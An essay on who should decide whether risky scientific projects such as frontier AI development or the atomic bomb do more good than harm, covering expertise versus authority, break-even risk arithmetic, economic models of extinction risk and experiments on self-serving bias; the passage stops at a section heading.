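# Who decides whether a risky scientific project does more good than harm

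## The question and the people who might answer it

Some scientific projects promise large benefits but also endanger people who take no part in them. Physicists built the atomic bomb, virologists altered bird flu to learn how it might spread between mammals, and a few companies are now building AI systems that some of their own staff think could kill everyone. The scientists who propose such a project are usually the ones who judge whether its benefits are likely to outweigh its harms, and they stand to gain money, status or satisfaction if the answer is yes. An old problem in the ethics of science is whether their judgement deserves trust and who else could make it.

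In September 2026 this question became a public quarrel about AI. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The critic Dave Karpf replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), accepting that Amodei is sincere but asking why the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. None of the three men called the work safe, but they disagreed about who should make the decisions.

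### Fact, competence and right

"Is it worth the risk?" sounds like a single question. People who argue about it are often arguing about three:

- The question of fact: do the project's benefits exceed its harms?
- The question of competence: who is most likely to judge that correctly?
- The question of right: who may decide for the people exposed to the risk?

The person who correctly judges that a project would do more good than harm may not have the right to decide whether it goes ahead. Suppose a geologist wants to drill for hot water beneath a valley town. The well would heat four thousand homes cheaply for decades, but drilling might set off an earthquake. After studying the local fault for ten years, she puts the chance of a damaging quake at one in ten thousand. Suppose also that she is right, and that the well is worth having at those odds. The residents, whose houses would fall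 down in a quake, vote against the well because of a rumour about another town. They are mistaken, but the decision is theirs, and the geologist may not drill in spite of it.

If her firm will pay her a bonus on the day drilling starts, a seismologist from elsewhere with no bonus might be the safer judge, despite having less local knowledge. Competence here means being likely to reach the correct verdict, which depends only partly on knowledge.

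In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, the philosopher David Estlund gave the name "expert/boss fallacy" to the mistake of inferring a right to rule from expertise. He objected, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the old argument against democracy that he was criticizing: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and if there are true answers, the people who know them should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that political questions have true answers or that knowledge of them is so concentrated. Estlund thinks neither reply settles the matter and instead attacks the claim that those who know the answers should rule. Reasonable citizens could doubt that the supposed experts really know best, and he thinks this possibility is enough to prevent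 "the experts decided" from being a justification that everyone must accept.

This makes his argument useful for risky science, where the first two steps are often true. There is a fact about how likely the fault is to slip, and the geologist knows more about it than the town does. One can accept both points and still hold, as Estlund does in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, that expertise does not give someone authority.

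Estlund was writing about votes and laws, and a laboratory does not command anybody. Still, a person who cannot avoid a risk is in much the same position as someone who cannot decline to be governed by a law, so his argument seems to apply to large, unavoidable dangers. It applies less well to a small hazard that people can avoid by staying away. It also does not show that experts may never decide. Estlund added in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that he did not mean his question rhetorically, that a majority bosses people too, and that the question sometimes has a good answer. Consent is the obvious one, as when a patient hands decisions to a surgeon. The townspeople could likewise have voted to let the geologist decide.

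In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI development depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed in advance. He is right that any verdict on a project must assume a particular way of carrying it out. But this also makes the developers harder to accept as judges. If the risk depends on their conduct, then their estimate of it is partly a prediction of how careful they will be, and few people are good at predicting that about themselves.

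### How the AI debate mixes them

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). In response to Coxon's resignation, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, Nolan reported. His estimate bears on the question of fact, but it covers only the harm side and leaves open who should act on it.

Coxon moves between the questions from one sentence to the next in his posts, which The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", an office messaging service. This objection is about who has the right to decide, and it would stand even if the gamble were a good one. He then wrote that hurrying through alignment research should require "extraordinary confidence" that no better path exists. A company could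 in principle meet this second demand with excellent evidence, but no amount of evidence would answer the first objection.

In a television interview in November 2025, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," he answered, according to Fortune (2025), and he said that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Yet in his November 2026 essay he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is reassuring, but it still lets the company's own belief determine whether the work continues, which is the arrangement that made him uncomfortable.

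Several academic papers try to separate the questions. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) discusses the document in which Anthropic sets out principles for its AI model Claude. The paper grants that the company decides thoughtfully but denies that this gives it any democratic authority. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines public essays by the heads of AI companies and finds that they instead treat the technology's enormous importance as grounds for private firms' authority to govern it. That importance seems, if anything, to weaken the firms' claim, since the more people a decision affects, the more of them have a claim to be asked.

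*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists "safe" and "legitimate" separately among seven properties that one should want in any project to build advanced AI. A safe project deploys nothing until rigorous tests have shown that it will not cause a catastrophe. A legitimate one follows a process that people widely accept as fair, and spreads the benefits broadly. A company's project could be safe without being legitimate. According to the paper, corporate projects face this problem only after a certain stage of development, when a private actor begins to make decisions that could affect humanity as a whole. That seems a sensible limit, since ordinary software does not need a public mandate.

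### Interests, and who is free of them

An interest here is anything a judge stands to gain or lose by the verdict. Money is the most obvious kind, but career, curiosity, loyalty to colleagues and the wish to be first also count. A person has a conflict of interest when their own interest could distort a judgement that others rely on. The geologist with the bonus has one. If she were drilling on her own empty island, she would have the same interest but no conflict, because nobody else would depend on her estimate.

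The word "could" in that definition matters, because saying that someone has a conflict of interest describes their position without accusing them of lying or even of being wrong. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but still thinks readers should discount proposals that would all benefit Amodei's company.

Interests can lead scientists to exaggerate danger as well as to play it down. Some people in Silicon Valley say that Amodei exaggerates the risks of AI to improve Anthropic's reputation and sales, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*; he replies that his concerns are genuine. An outsider who learns that someone judging a risk has an interest in the outcome therefore knows that the judgment may be biased, but often not by how much or in which direction.

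A disinterested person has no personal stake in the verdict. The word causes confusion because everyday English now also uses it to mean "bored". Ignorance alone does not make a judge disinterested. A judge at a fraud trial may find the case fascinating and know a great deal about accounting, and still be disinterested if she gains nothing from either outcome.

### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because these systems change quickly, lawmakers who need a fixed definition have used computing power as a stand-in for capability. The Californian law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained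 or begun to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Since a fixed threshold will become outdated, the law also requires a state department to reconsider the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

Only a handful of companies do this work. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts grades the safety practices of nine leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American or American-owned; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese; and Mistral is French. xAI has since become SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The index grades safety, not capability, so inclusion does not mean that a company is as capable as the strongest developers.

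### The possible deciders

Five candidates come up whenever people argue about who should judge a dangerous project.

The researcher knows the work in the most detail, including its unpublished failures, and stands to gain pay, reputation and the pleasure of finding out. In AI the researcher usually works for a company, which has interests of its own. Nolan reports that when Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. Nolan also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems. Speaking for himself, Marks said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If he is right, the people who know the most about the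 danger also have the most at stake in the decision.

The profession, meaning everyone who works in the field, knows the field's methods and can catch an individual's mistakes, but it also stands to gain funding, prestige and freedom from outside rules. Its members sometimes argue against what would be convenient for them. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter carries some weight because the signatories earn their living from this work, though a slowdown that bound every company would set each company back less than stopping alone.

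An independent committee consists of people who neither work on the project nor profit from it. They rely on their own knowledge and what the researchers choose to show them. They may still gain fees, influence or, as Karpf warns about outside evaluators of AI companies, a later job with the organisation under review.

The government can compel people to hand over information and may know from its intelligence services what rival countries are doing, but it stands to gain military strength, tax revenue and votes from the project. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that the government regulates AI companies that it also relies on for its own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an accord on voluntary AI safeguards with the leaders of six technology companies. At the event he described AI as a contest with China. "Whoever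 wins super intelligence wins," he said, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. A government that sees itself as competing in that contest is poorly placed to judge the project impartially, whatever its legal authority.

The public knows what it values and how much danger it will accept, but it knows little about the technology. It stands to gain from the cures and the wealth and to suffer from the disasters, so its claim to decide rests far more on its right to a say than on its competence. Its members also have different interests. Delay harms a patient waiting for a treatment, while a worker whose job the same technology threatens may welcome the delay.

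*Who Can Say No?* adds investors, who are rarely named among those who should decide and who, in its words, "have priced speed, not risk". More broadly, the paper argues that companies, investors and countries push one another along until nobody can refuse. In practice, AI developers have kept the decision. CBS News reported in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety, so companies largely policed themselves. California's law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to review those assessments before releasing a model, but the developers still carry out the review and decide whether to release.

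## What it means for the good to outweigh the evil

Whether a project's benefits exceed its harms sounds like a question for arithmetic, and in the simplest case it is one. Suppose the project can end in only two ways: it succeeds and brings a benefit B, or it ends in disaster and brings a loss L. Both count from the same starting point, which is how things would have gone without the project. If p is the chance of disaster, then 1 − p is the chance of success, and the good outweighs the evil when

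(1 − p)B > pL

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side is the expected harm. Subtracting the right from the left gives the project's net good. The two sides are equal when p = B/(B + L), the break-even probability. If the real chance of disaster is lower than that, the project does more good than harm on average.

Suppose that, for the public, success is a gain of 1 and disaster is a loss of 99, so the break-even probability of disaster is 1%. A researcher on the project shares the public's benefit but would also win a prize and a promotion. For her, success is a gain of 10 and disaster is a loss of 90, so her break-even probability is 10%. Suppose also that everyone agrees the chance of disaster is 5%. The public then expects to gain 0.95 and lose 4.95, a net loss of 4. The researcher expects to gain 9.5 and lose 4.5, a net gain of 5. She therefore wants to go ahead although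 the public wants her to stop, even though they agree on the facts.

It is little reassurance that a disaster would also kill the scientists running a dangerous project. Even if the researcher's loss from a disaster were 99, the same as the public's, her break-even probability would still be about 9%, because nearly all of the gap between her break-even probability and the public's comes from what she gains by succeeding. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, than humanity as a whole would.

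Putting numbers on B and L is much harder than using the formula. Rajczi (2004), in *Making Risk-Benefit Assessments of Medical Research Protocols*, discusses the boards that review medical experiments on people. He imagines an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a treatment that slightly eases the nausea of 5,000 cancer patients. Each of its 100 participants runs a 1 in 15,000 risk of dying four months early. Rajczi admits that he has no idea whether this experiment does more good than harm. Multiplying the numbers shows that it does if losing four months of life is less than 75 times as bad as a little relief from nausea is good. But he doubts that anyone has a firm enough grasp of such values to say, and in real cases the probabilities are rough too.

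Rajczi grants that a rough judgement may be possible when the good and the evil are grossly unequal. The end of the world ought to be such a case, and physicists once had to consider that possibility.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists at Berkeley to study how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview (reproduced in Horgan 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). Emil Konopinski later did better calculations.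 Bethe said that at the first test, in July 1945, he worried only that the bomb would fail to go off.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the test, so the decision to go ahead must have rested on earlier work. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* explains the report's reasoning. Very hot air gains energy from fusion but loses it as fast electrons give off radiation that escapes. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Where the physicists were unsure, they overstated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion released as much energy as possible. Even so, the losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains.

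The margin of 1.6, small as it sounds for the survival of life on Earth, applied only at temperatures of tens of billions of degrees. No bomb then under consideration could reach those temperatures, and other effects widened the margin. The report still ended with a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and with a call for more work.

Compton remembered the episode differently. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported in *The American Weekly* that he had decided to go on only if the chance of ignition came out below three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also gives the threshold as three in a million. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) notes that a newspaper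 made the same switch and says that three in a million is right.

There are good reasons to doubt the whole story. It comes from one man's memory, recounted in another person's words 14 years after the test. Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations. More seriously, LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss and does not yield a probability, so it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated a figure just under three in a million. The post on Zhao's comment suggests treating Compton's claims as apocryphal. Bethe's memory may not be perfect either. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan prints, suspects that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and was playing down how much concern remained in 1945. Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and that group got essentially the same result.

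Suppose, though, that Compton did set the threshold at three in a million. By the break-even formula, he would be treating the end of humanity as about 333,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. That would make him far more cautious than the researcher in the invented example, but the limit is less cautious than it sounds. The world had more than two billion people, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means an average of more than 6,000 deaths, not counting anyone born later.

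Compton would have been setting this limit for people in every country, including neutral ones, who did not know the question existed. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but objects that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review and that they had a motive to find the bomb safe. He adds that arguably no single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, should have decided for humanity whether the checking was thorough enough. He is also wary of tiny probabilities that rest on a calculation, since the calculation may be wrong. In 1954 American bomb designers predicted a yield of 5 megatons for the Castle Bravo test, but the actual yield was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

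A head of government would not necessarily have been a better judge. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, recalled telling Hitler that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise to keep a chain reaction under control. In Speer's account, which Ord quotes, Hitler was not delighted, but he occasionally joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability p that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. An estimate of p would be useful, but it doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. A company could estimate p honestly, compare it with a break-even probability based on its own gains, and proceed at a level of risk that nobody outside the company would accept.

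### Trading a risk of extinction for wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) builds an economic model of what risk would be worth taking for society as a whole, leaving aside any company's private gains. He supposes that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, from the roughly 2% Americans have been used to, but that each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. Jones says he made up the risk figures.

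To compare growth with death, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. At first, each year of running the AI carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so running the AI makes sense. But as people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. Once it is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss reaches 10% too, and society should stop.

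How soon that happens depends on how fast extra wealth loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich a person already is. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling that no amount of money can lift. The results differ enormously:

| How fast extra wealth loses value | Years of running the AI | Rise in living standards | Total risk of extinction accepted |
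|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The reason for the drop is easiest to see at γ = 2. On a scale where death is zero, an average American today already has six-sevenths of all the well-being that money could bring. Even infinite wealth would add only the last seventh, so it makes little sense to risk the rest for it. All three rows are based on the same assumed facts about AI and differ only in a judgement about what money is worth. The facts also matter, because if the annual risk is 2%, the cost starts at 12%, and society should never switch the AI on under any of the three assumptions.

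In a second version of the model, society faces a single gamble at the moment it adopts AI. Jones's cutoff is the same as the break-even probability, where L is everything people would have had without AI and B is the improvement. With growth of 10%, the cutoff is 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Jones then supposes that AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100. The cutoffs rise to 57%, 29% and 26.5%, because extra years are not subject to the ceiling that makes extra money nearly worthless, and years of life are also what a disaster would take away.

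I don't want anyone to rely on these exact percentages, and neither does Jones, who says he built the model to show which assumptions matter.

Under this model, reasonable people might disagree because their incomes differ. Extra income would still change a great deal for someone in a very poor country, so that person has more reason to take the gamble than someone who is already comfortable.

### Whose lives count

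In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) initially counts years of life rather than money. He considers only people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting stance. They have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) ended ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any p below about 97%.

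The arithmetic is correct, and it shows how large a risk this kind of calculation can justify. At a 96% risk, the gamble would kill everyone 24 times out of 25, yet it would still raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would take that bet. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and in his later models, each additional year counts for less. The result also depends on the promised 1,400 years. If success brought only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk under this calculation would fall to one in three.

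The people he counts do not all have the same interests. He argues that the old and the sick, who have less time to wait for a safer launch, and the poor, who have less to lose, should prefer an earlier date than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. He also notes that participants in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", which would put them in the position of the researcher with a B of 10.

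Bostrom leaves out future generations and any AI systems that might matter morally. Including future people can change the answer a lot, in either direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if humanity survives, 100 people will be born for every person now alive, each living 80 years. A disaster would then destroy 8,040 years of life per living person, rather than the 40 Bostrom counted. If only people now alive gain from superintelligence, the break-even probability falls from 97% to about 14%. If the future people would also live for 1,400 years, it is 94%.

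Jones finds the same split. In a case where AI brings unlimited wealth and γ is 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay as they are, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Caring about future generations therefore doesn't always favour caution. It depends on whether they could get the same benefits later by a safer route. If they could, they would lose little from a delay but everything from extinction. Bostrom's earlier work, from 2003, counted future generations and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

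In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that he sees it as one possible part of a more complex view. A critic in the discussion predicted that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration without its qualifications. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reckoning he has more reason than a younger person to want an early launch.

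### Risks to people who never agreed

All of these models add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. In the invented example, the public expects to lose 4. If the researcher's employer expected to gain 6, the total would be positive, but the public would still be worse off. Many people think a positive total does not justify imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it or who get none of the benefit.

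Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer than most fields. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered within a week. Two others drank sea water, which Lind strongly suspected was useless. The experiment pointed to a cure that eventually rid the Royal Navy of scurvy, so its benefits surely outweighed its harms. *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the question of whether Lind nonetheless sacrificed the sailors who drank sea water, since they were patients in his care.

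Rajczi rejects the rule that an experiment must do more good than harm. In his view, a government-mandated board is deciding whether one person may make an offer to another, and in a liberal society it should allow the offer if competent, informed people would accept it. An experiment could pass this test even if it did more harm than good. The rule works for medical experiments because they have volunteers, but a burning atmosphere or an uncontrolled AI would also kill people who had refused the offer.

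The usual reply to requiring everyone's consent is that nearly everything people do puts others at some risk, so the rule would bring ordinary life to a halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions driving, flushing waste down the drain and getting a dog. This reply refutes the case for an absolute ban on imposing risk, but it is less useful for defending any particular risk. The risks of driving are small, and most of the people who bear them also travel by road or depend on things that do. A project that endangers everyone while a few people get most of the benefits looks quite different.

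A better reply is that refusing also has victims. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and those whom superintelligence might have saved did not consent to a delay. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation. But surgeons operate on a patient who has agreed to it, while launching a superintelligence would be more like operating on the whole ward because some of the patients had asked for it. The comparison supports the claim that the risk could be worth taking, but it doesn't settle who has the right to take it.

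### Compared with what?

B and L both measure a difference from what would happen if the project did not go ahead. Changing this baseline can reverse the verdict. Under American rules for medical research, which Rajczi quotes, review boards must leave out the risks and benefits of treatment that participants would have received anyway. Sea water, for example, was already used to treat scurvy, so the two of Lind's sailors who drank it may have been no worse off than under another surgeon.

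How much risk a benefit justifies depends partly on what would happen without it. In Jones's model with γ at 2, instant unlimited wealth would justify a 14% risk of extinction if living standards would otherwise stand still, but only a 7% risk if they would otherwise keep growing by 2% a year, as he assumes.

Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. Suppose that the risk today is 20%. Launching now gives people an expected 1,120 years, far more than the 40 they would have without a launch. But if two years of safety work would cut the risk to 10%, waiting gives them about 1,200, even though one person in twenty would die in the meantime. Bostrom's fuller models compare launching now with waiting, and the best delay in them is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety work very slow. In many of them, it is best to pause briefly once the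 system exists and researchers can test it directly.

The baseline may also contain the same danger. Ord notes that if Teller's fear had been right, a German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere just as an American one could. In the invented example, the public's break-even probability is 1%. If a rival would otherwise run the same project with a 5% chance of disaster and no benefit to the public, the break-even probability rises to almost 6%, and a project with a 5% risk becomes worth doing. This assumes that going ahead stops the rival, because if both projects run, the public faces both risks.

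The decision can also affect what the rival does. Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what the Allied scientists knew, but he says signs of the American project slightly sped up the German one. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, the year Teller raised his question. Albert Einstein, who had signed the letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail.

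## How researchers' interests affect their judgement

The researcher in the invented example accepted more risk because of her prize and promotion, but she still estimated the risk correctly. Real interests can also distort a person's beliefs. Suppose the true risk is 15%, which is too high even for her because her break-even probability is 10%. If her hopes for the project lead her to estimate the risk at 8%, she will take a gamble that is bad for the public and for herself.

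A scientist who sincerely believes a wrong estimate of a risk is more persuasive than one who lies about it. She also can't be pressed into admitting the truth, as a liar might be, because she doesn't know it.

### What researchers stand to gain

Money influences what people work on as well as what they conclude. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 people who work on AI or biotechnology, many of them very senior. Several said that technical work pays best, so the best problem-solvers do that instead of working out how to govern the technology. One described people with technical skills who take an interest in policy and then go back to research for the salary.

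Scientists want publications, promotion and credit for being first, and these can matter even to those who care little about money. One interviewee wished that more people would work on predicting what a stretch of DNA does from its sequence alone, which would help in governing companies that make DNA to order. The interviewee said that funders prefer "sexier" projects and that the work can be very boring.

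Curiosity can also affect researchers' judgement. One researcher thought that the "joy and pleasure of discovery" was so powerful that scientists would find some reason to continue any line of research, however dangerous. A senior AI researcher said he would rather not think about policy at all, because he found it "boring and distressing". Nathan and Hyams call this attitude the engineering mindset, and they think it makes researchers less curious about rules and consequences. If so, some researchers never get round to judging the risks of their work.

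Loyalty to colleagues also makes researchers reluctant to call a project too dangerous, because doing so means telling their friends that they should stop too, and perhaps that they should lose their jobs. Attachment to a mission may be the hardest interest to notice, because the reluctance it causes feels like conscience. Someone who joined a project to cure a disease, or to make AI safe, would have to accept that years of effort had worked against that purpose.

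Financial interests are easier to deal with than friendships or curiosity, because a researcher can state what her shares are worth and can sell them. Declaring her curiosity would tell outsiders very little, since almost everyone in the field could make the same declaration. Barring curious people from judging research would exclude most of those who understand it.

### Experiments on people trying to be fair

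These interests would do less damage if people could set them aside when asked for an honest opinion. Economists, psychologists and lawyers have tested whether people can, mostly with lawsuits and company accounts, where researchers can easily give people the same facts but opposing interests.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a series of experiments in which pairs of students acted out a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One student played the motorcyclist, who wanted $100,000 in damages, and the other played the driver. Both read the evidence that a judge had read, then guessed how much the judge had awarded. On average, the motorcyclists' guesses were almost twice as high as the drivers'.

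Their own experiment used 98 business students, who earned a reward if their guesses came close to the judge's award. Each pair then had half an hour to settle the case. Both sides lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they failed to agree, and the outcome counted towards their course grades. Wishful thinking lowered the marks of students in pairs who received no further instructions. The motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by about $21,800 on average, and 35% of these pairs never settled.

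The remaining pairs first had to write down the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between their guesses was about $4,700, and only 4% failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute self-serving bias to selective evaluation of information. A participant assigned the motorcyclist's side in a lawsuit over a collision can sincerely find the driver's mistakes more important than the motorcyclist's. Babcock and Loewenstein also report biased judgements of fairness outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between Pennsylvania's school boards and teachers' unions.

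The size of the effect is still uncertain. In an influential 1995 experiment with the same lawsuit, people who learned which side they were on before reading the evidence settled less often than people who learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They consider their replication successful, although their statistical analysis gave most weight to the hypothesis of no effect on settlement.

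*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) is a larger study that gives stronger evidence about beliefs. Spamann randomly assigned 391 law students to be government lawyers, defence lawyers or judges when they argued a real insider-trading case in class, then asked them in an anonymous survey who would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, and the judges came in between. Most of the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some of them that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

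Briefly arguing for one side was enough to change what these students believed, even though they had no client to please and nothing to win. Spamann therefore calls this "role-induced bias" and avoids the word "self-serving". Outsiders can also use his method to detect bias without knowing the right answer. Because the students were assigned to sides at random, if the two groups disagree systematically, at least one of them must be wrong.

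*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 professional auditors, whose training might give them more discipline than students. An auditor's job is to check company accounts impartially. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

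The difference is modest, and it fell short of statistical significance on a second measure, based on what the auditors thought the correct figures were. But the auditors only had to imagine a client. They also had reasons to be on their guard, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed mentioned auditor bias.

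In a second experiment, members of the public acted as advisers to the buyer or the seller of an imaginary company. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned extra money if it was close to the estimate of a panel of experts. The experts' estimate was $14 million. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

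Some of these advisers received a fixed fee, while others earned more if their client got a better price. The type of payment made no significant difference to their private estimates. This suggests that removing a financial stake may leave much of the bias in place, but it doesn't show that money is harmless, because there were only 56 advisers and they stood to gain just a few dollars. In a third experiment, even advisers who never met their clients were biased towards them. More than half of the advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only a quarter were that close.

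Nobody in these experiments was a scientist judging a dangerous project. Scientists work on their projects for years, which might strengthen the bias, although Spamann's students were no more biased after five days in their roles than after half an hour. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

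### Why declaring an interest may not be enough

The usual remedy is to require whoever judges a project to disclose their interests, so that others can allow for them. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a guide to research on the subject, attributes most of the problem to unintentional bias in people who believe they are objective. Disclosure doesn't remove that kind of bias, but leaves others to correct for it.

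Declaring a conflict of interest could even make the advice worse. Daylian Cain wrote about the shortcomings of disclosure in part of a doctoral dissertation. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore raised the same concern about American accounting reforms. According to the accountant James Martin's summary of their article, they argued that investors cannot accurately allow for an auditor's conflict of interest, and that auditors who disclose one might become more biased.

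Declaring an interest can leave the listener worse informed. Suppose an adviser usually overstates a project's value by 10%. After declaring his interest, he feels that the listener has had fair warning and overstates it by 20%. If she discounts his advice by only 5%, her estimate is further from the true value than it would have been without the declaration.

Disclosing interests is still useful because it shows outsiders where to look more closely. But the judgement of Babcock's students improved when they wrote down the weaknesses in their own case, so a research team might do better to list the strongest reasons its project could go wrong. This may have been easier for students who had spent about an hour on a lawsuit than it would be for a team that had spent ten years on a project.

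### Moral disengagement

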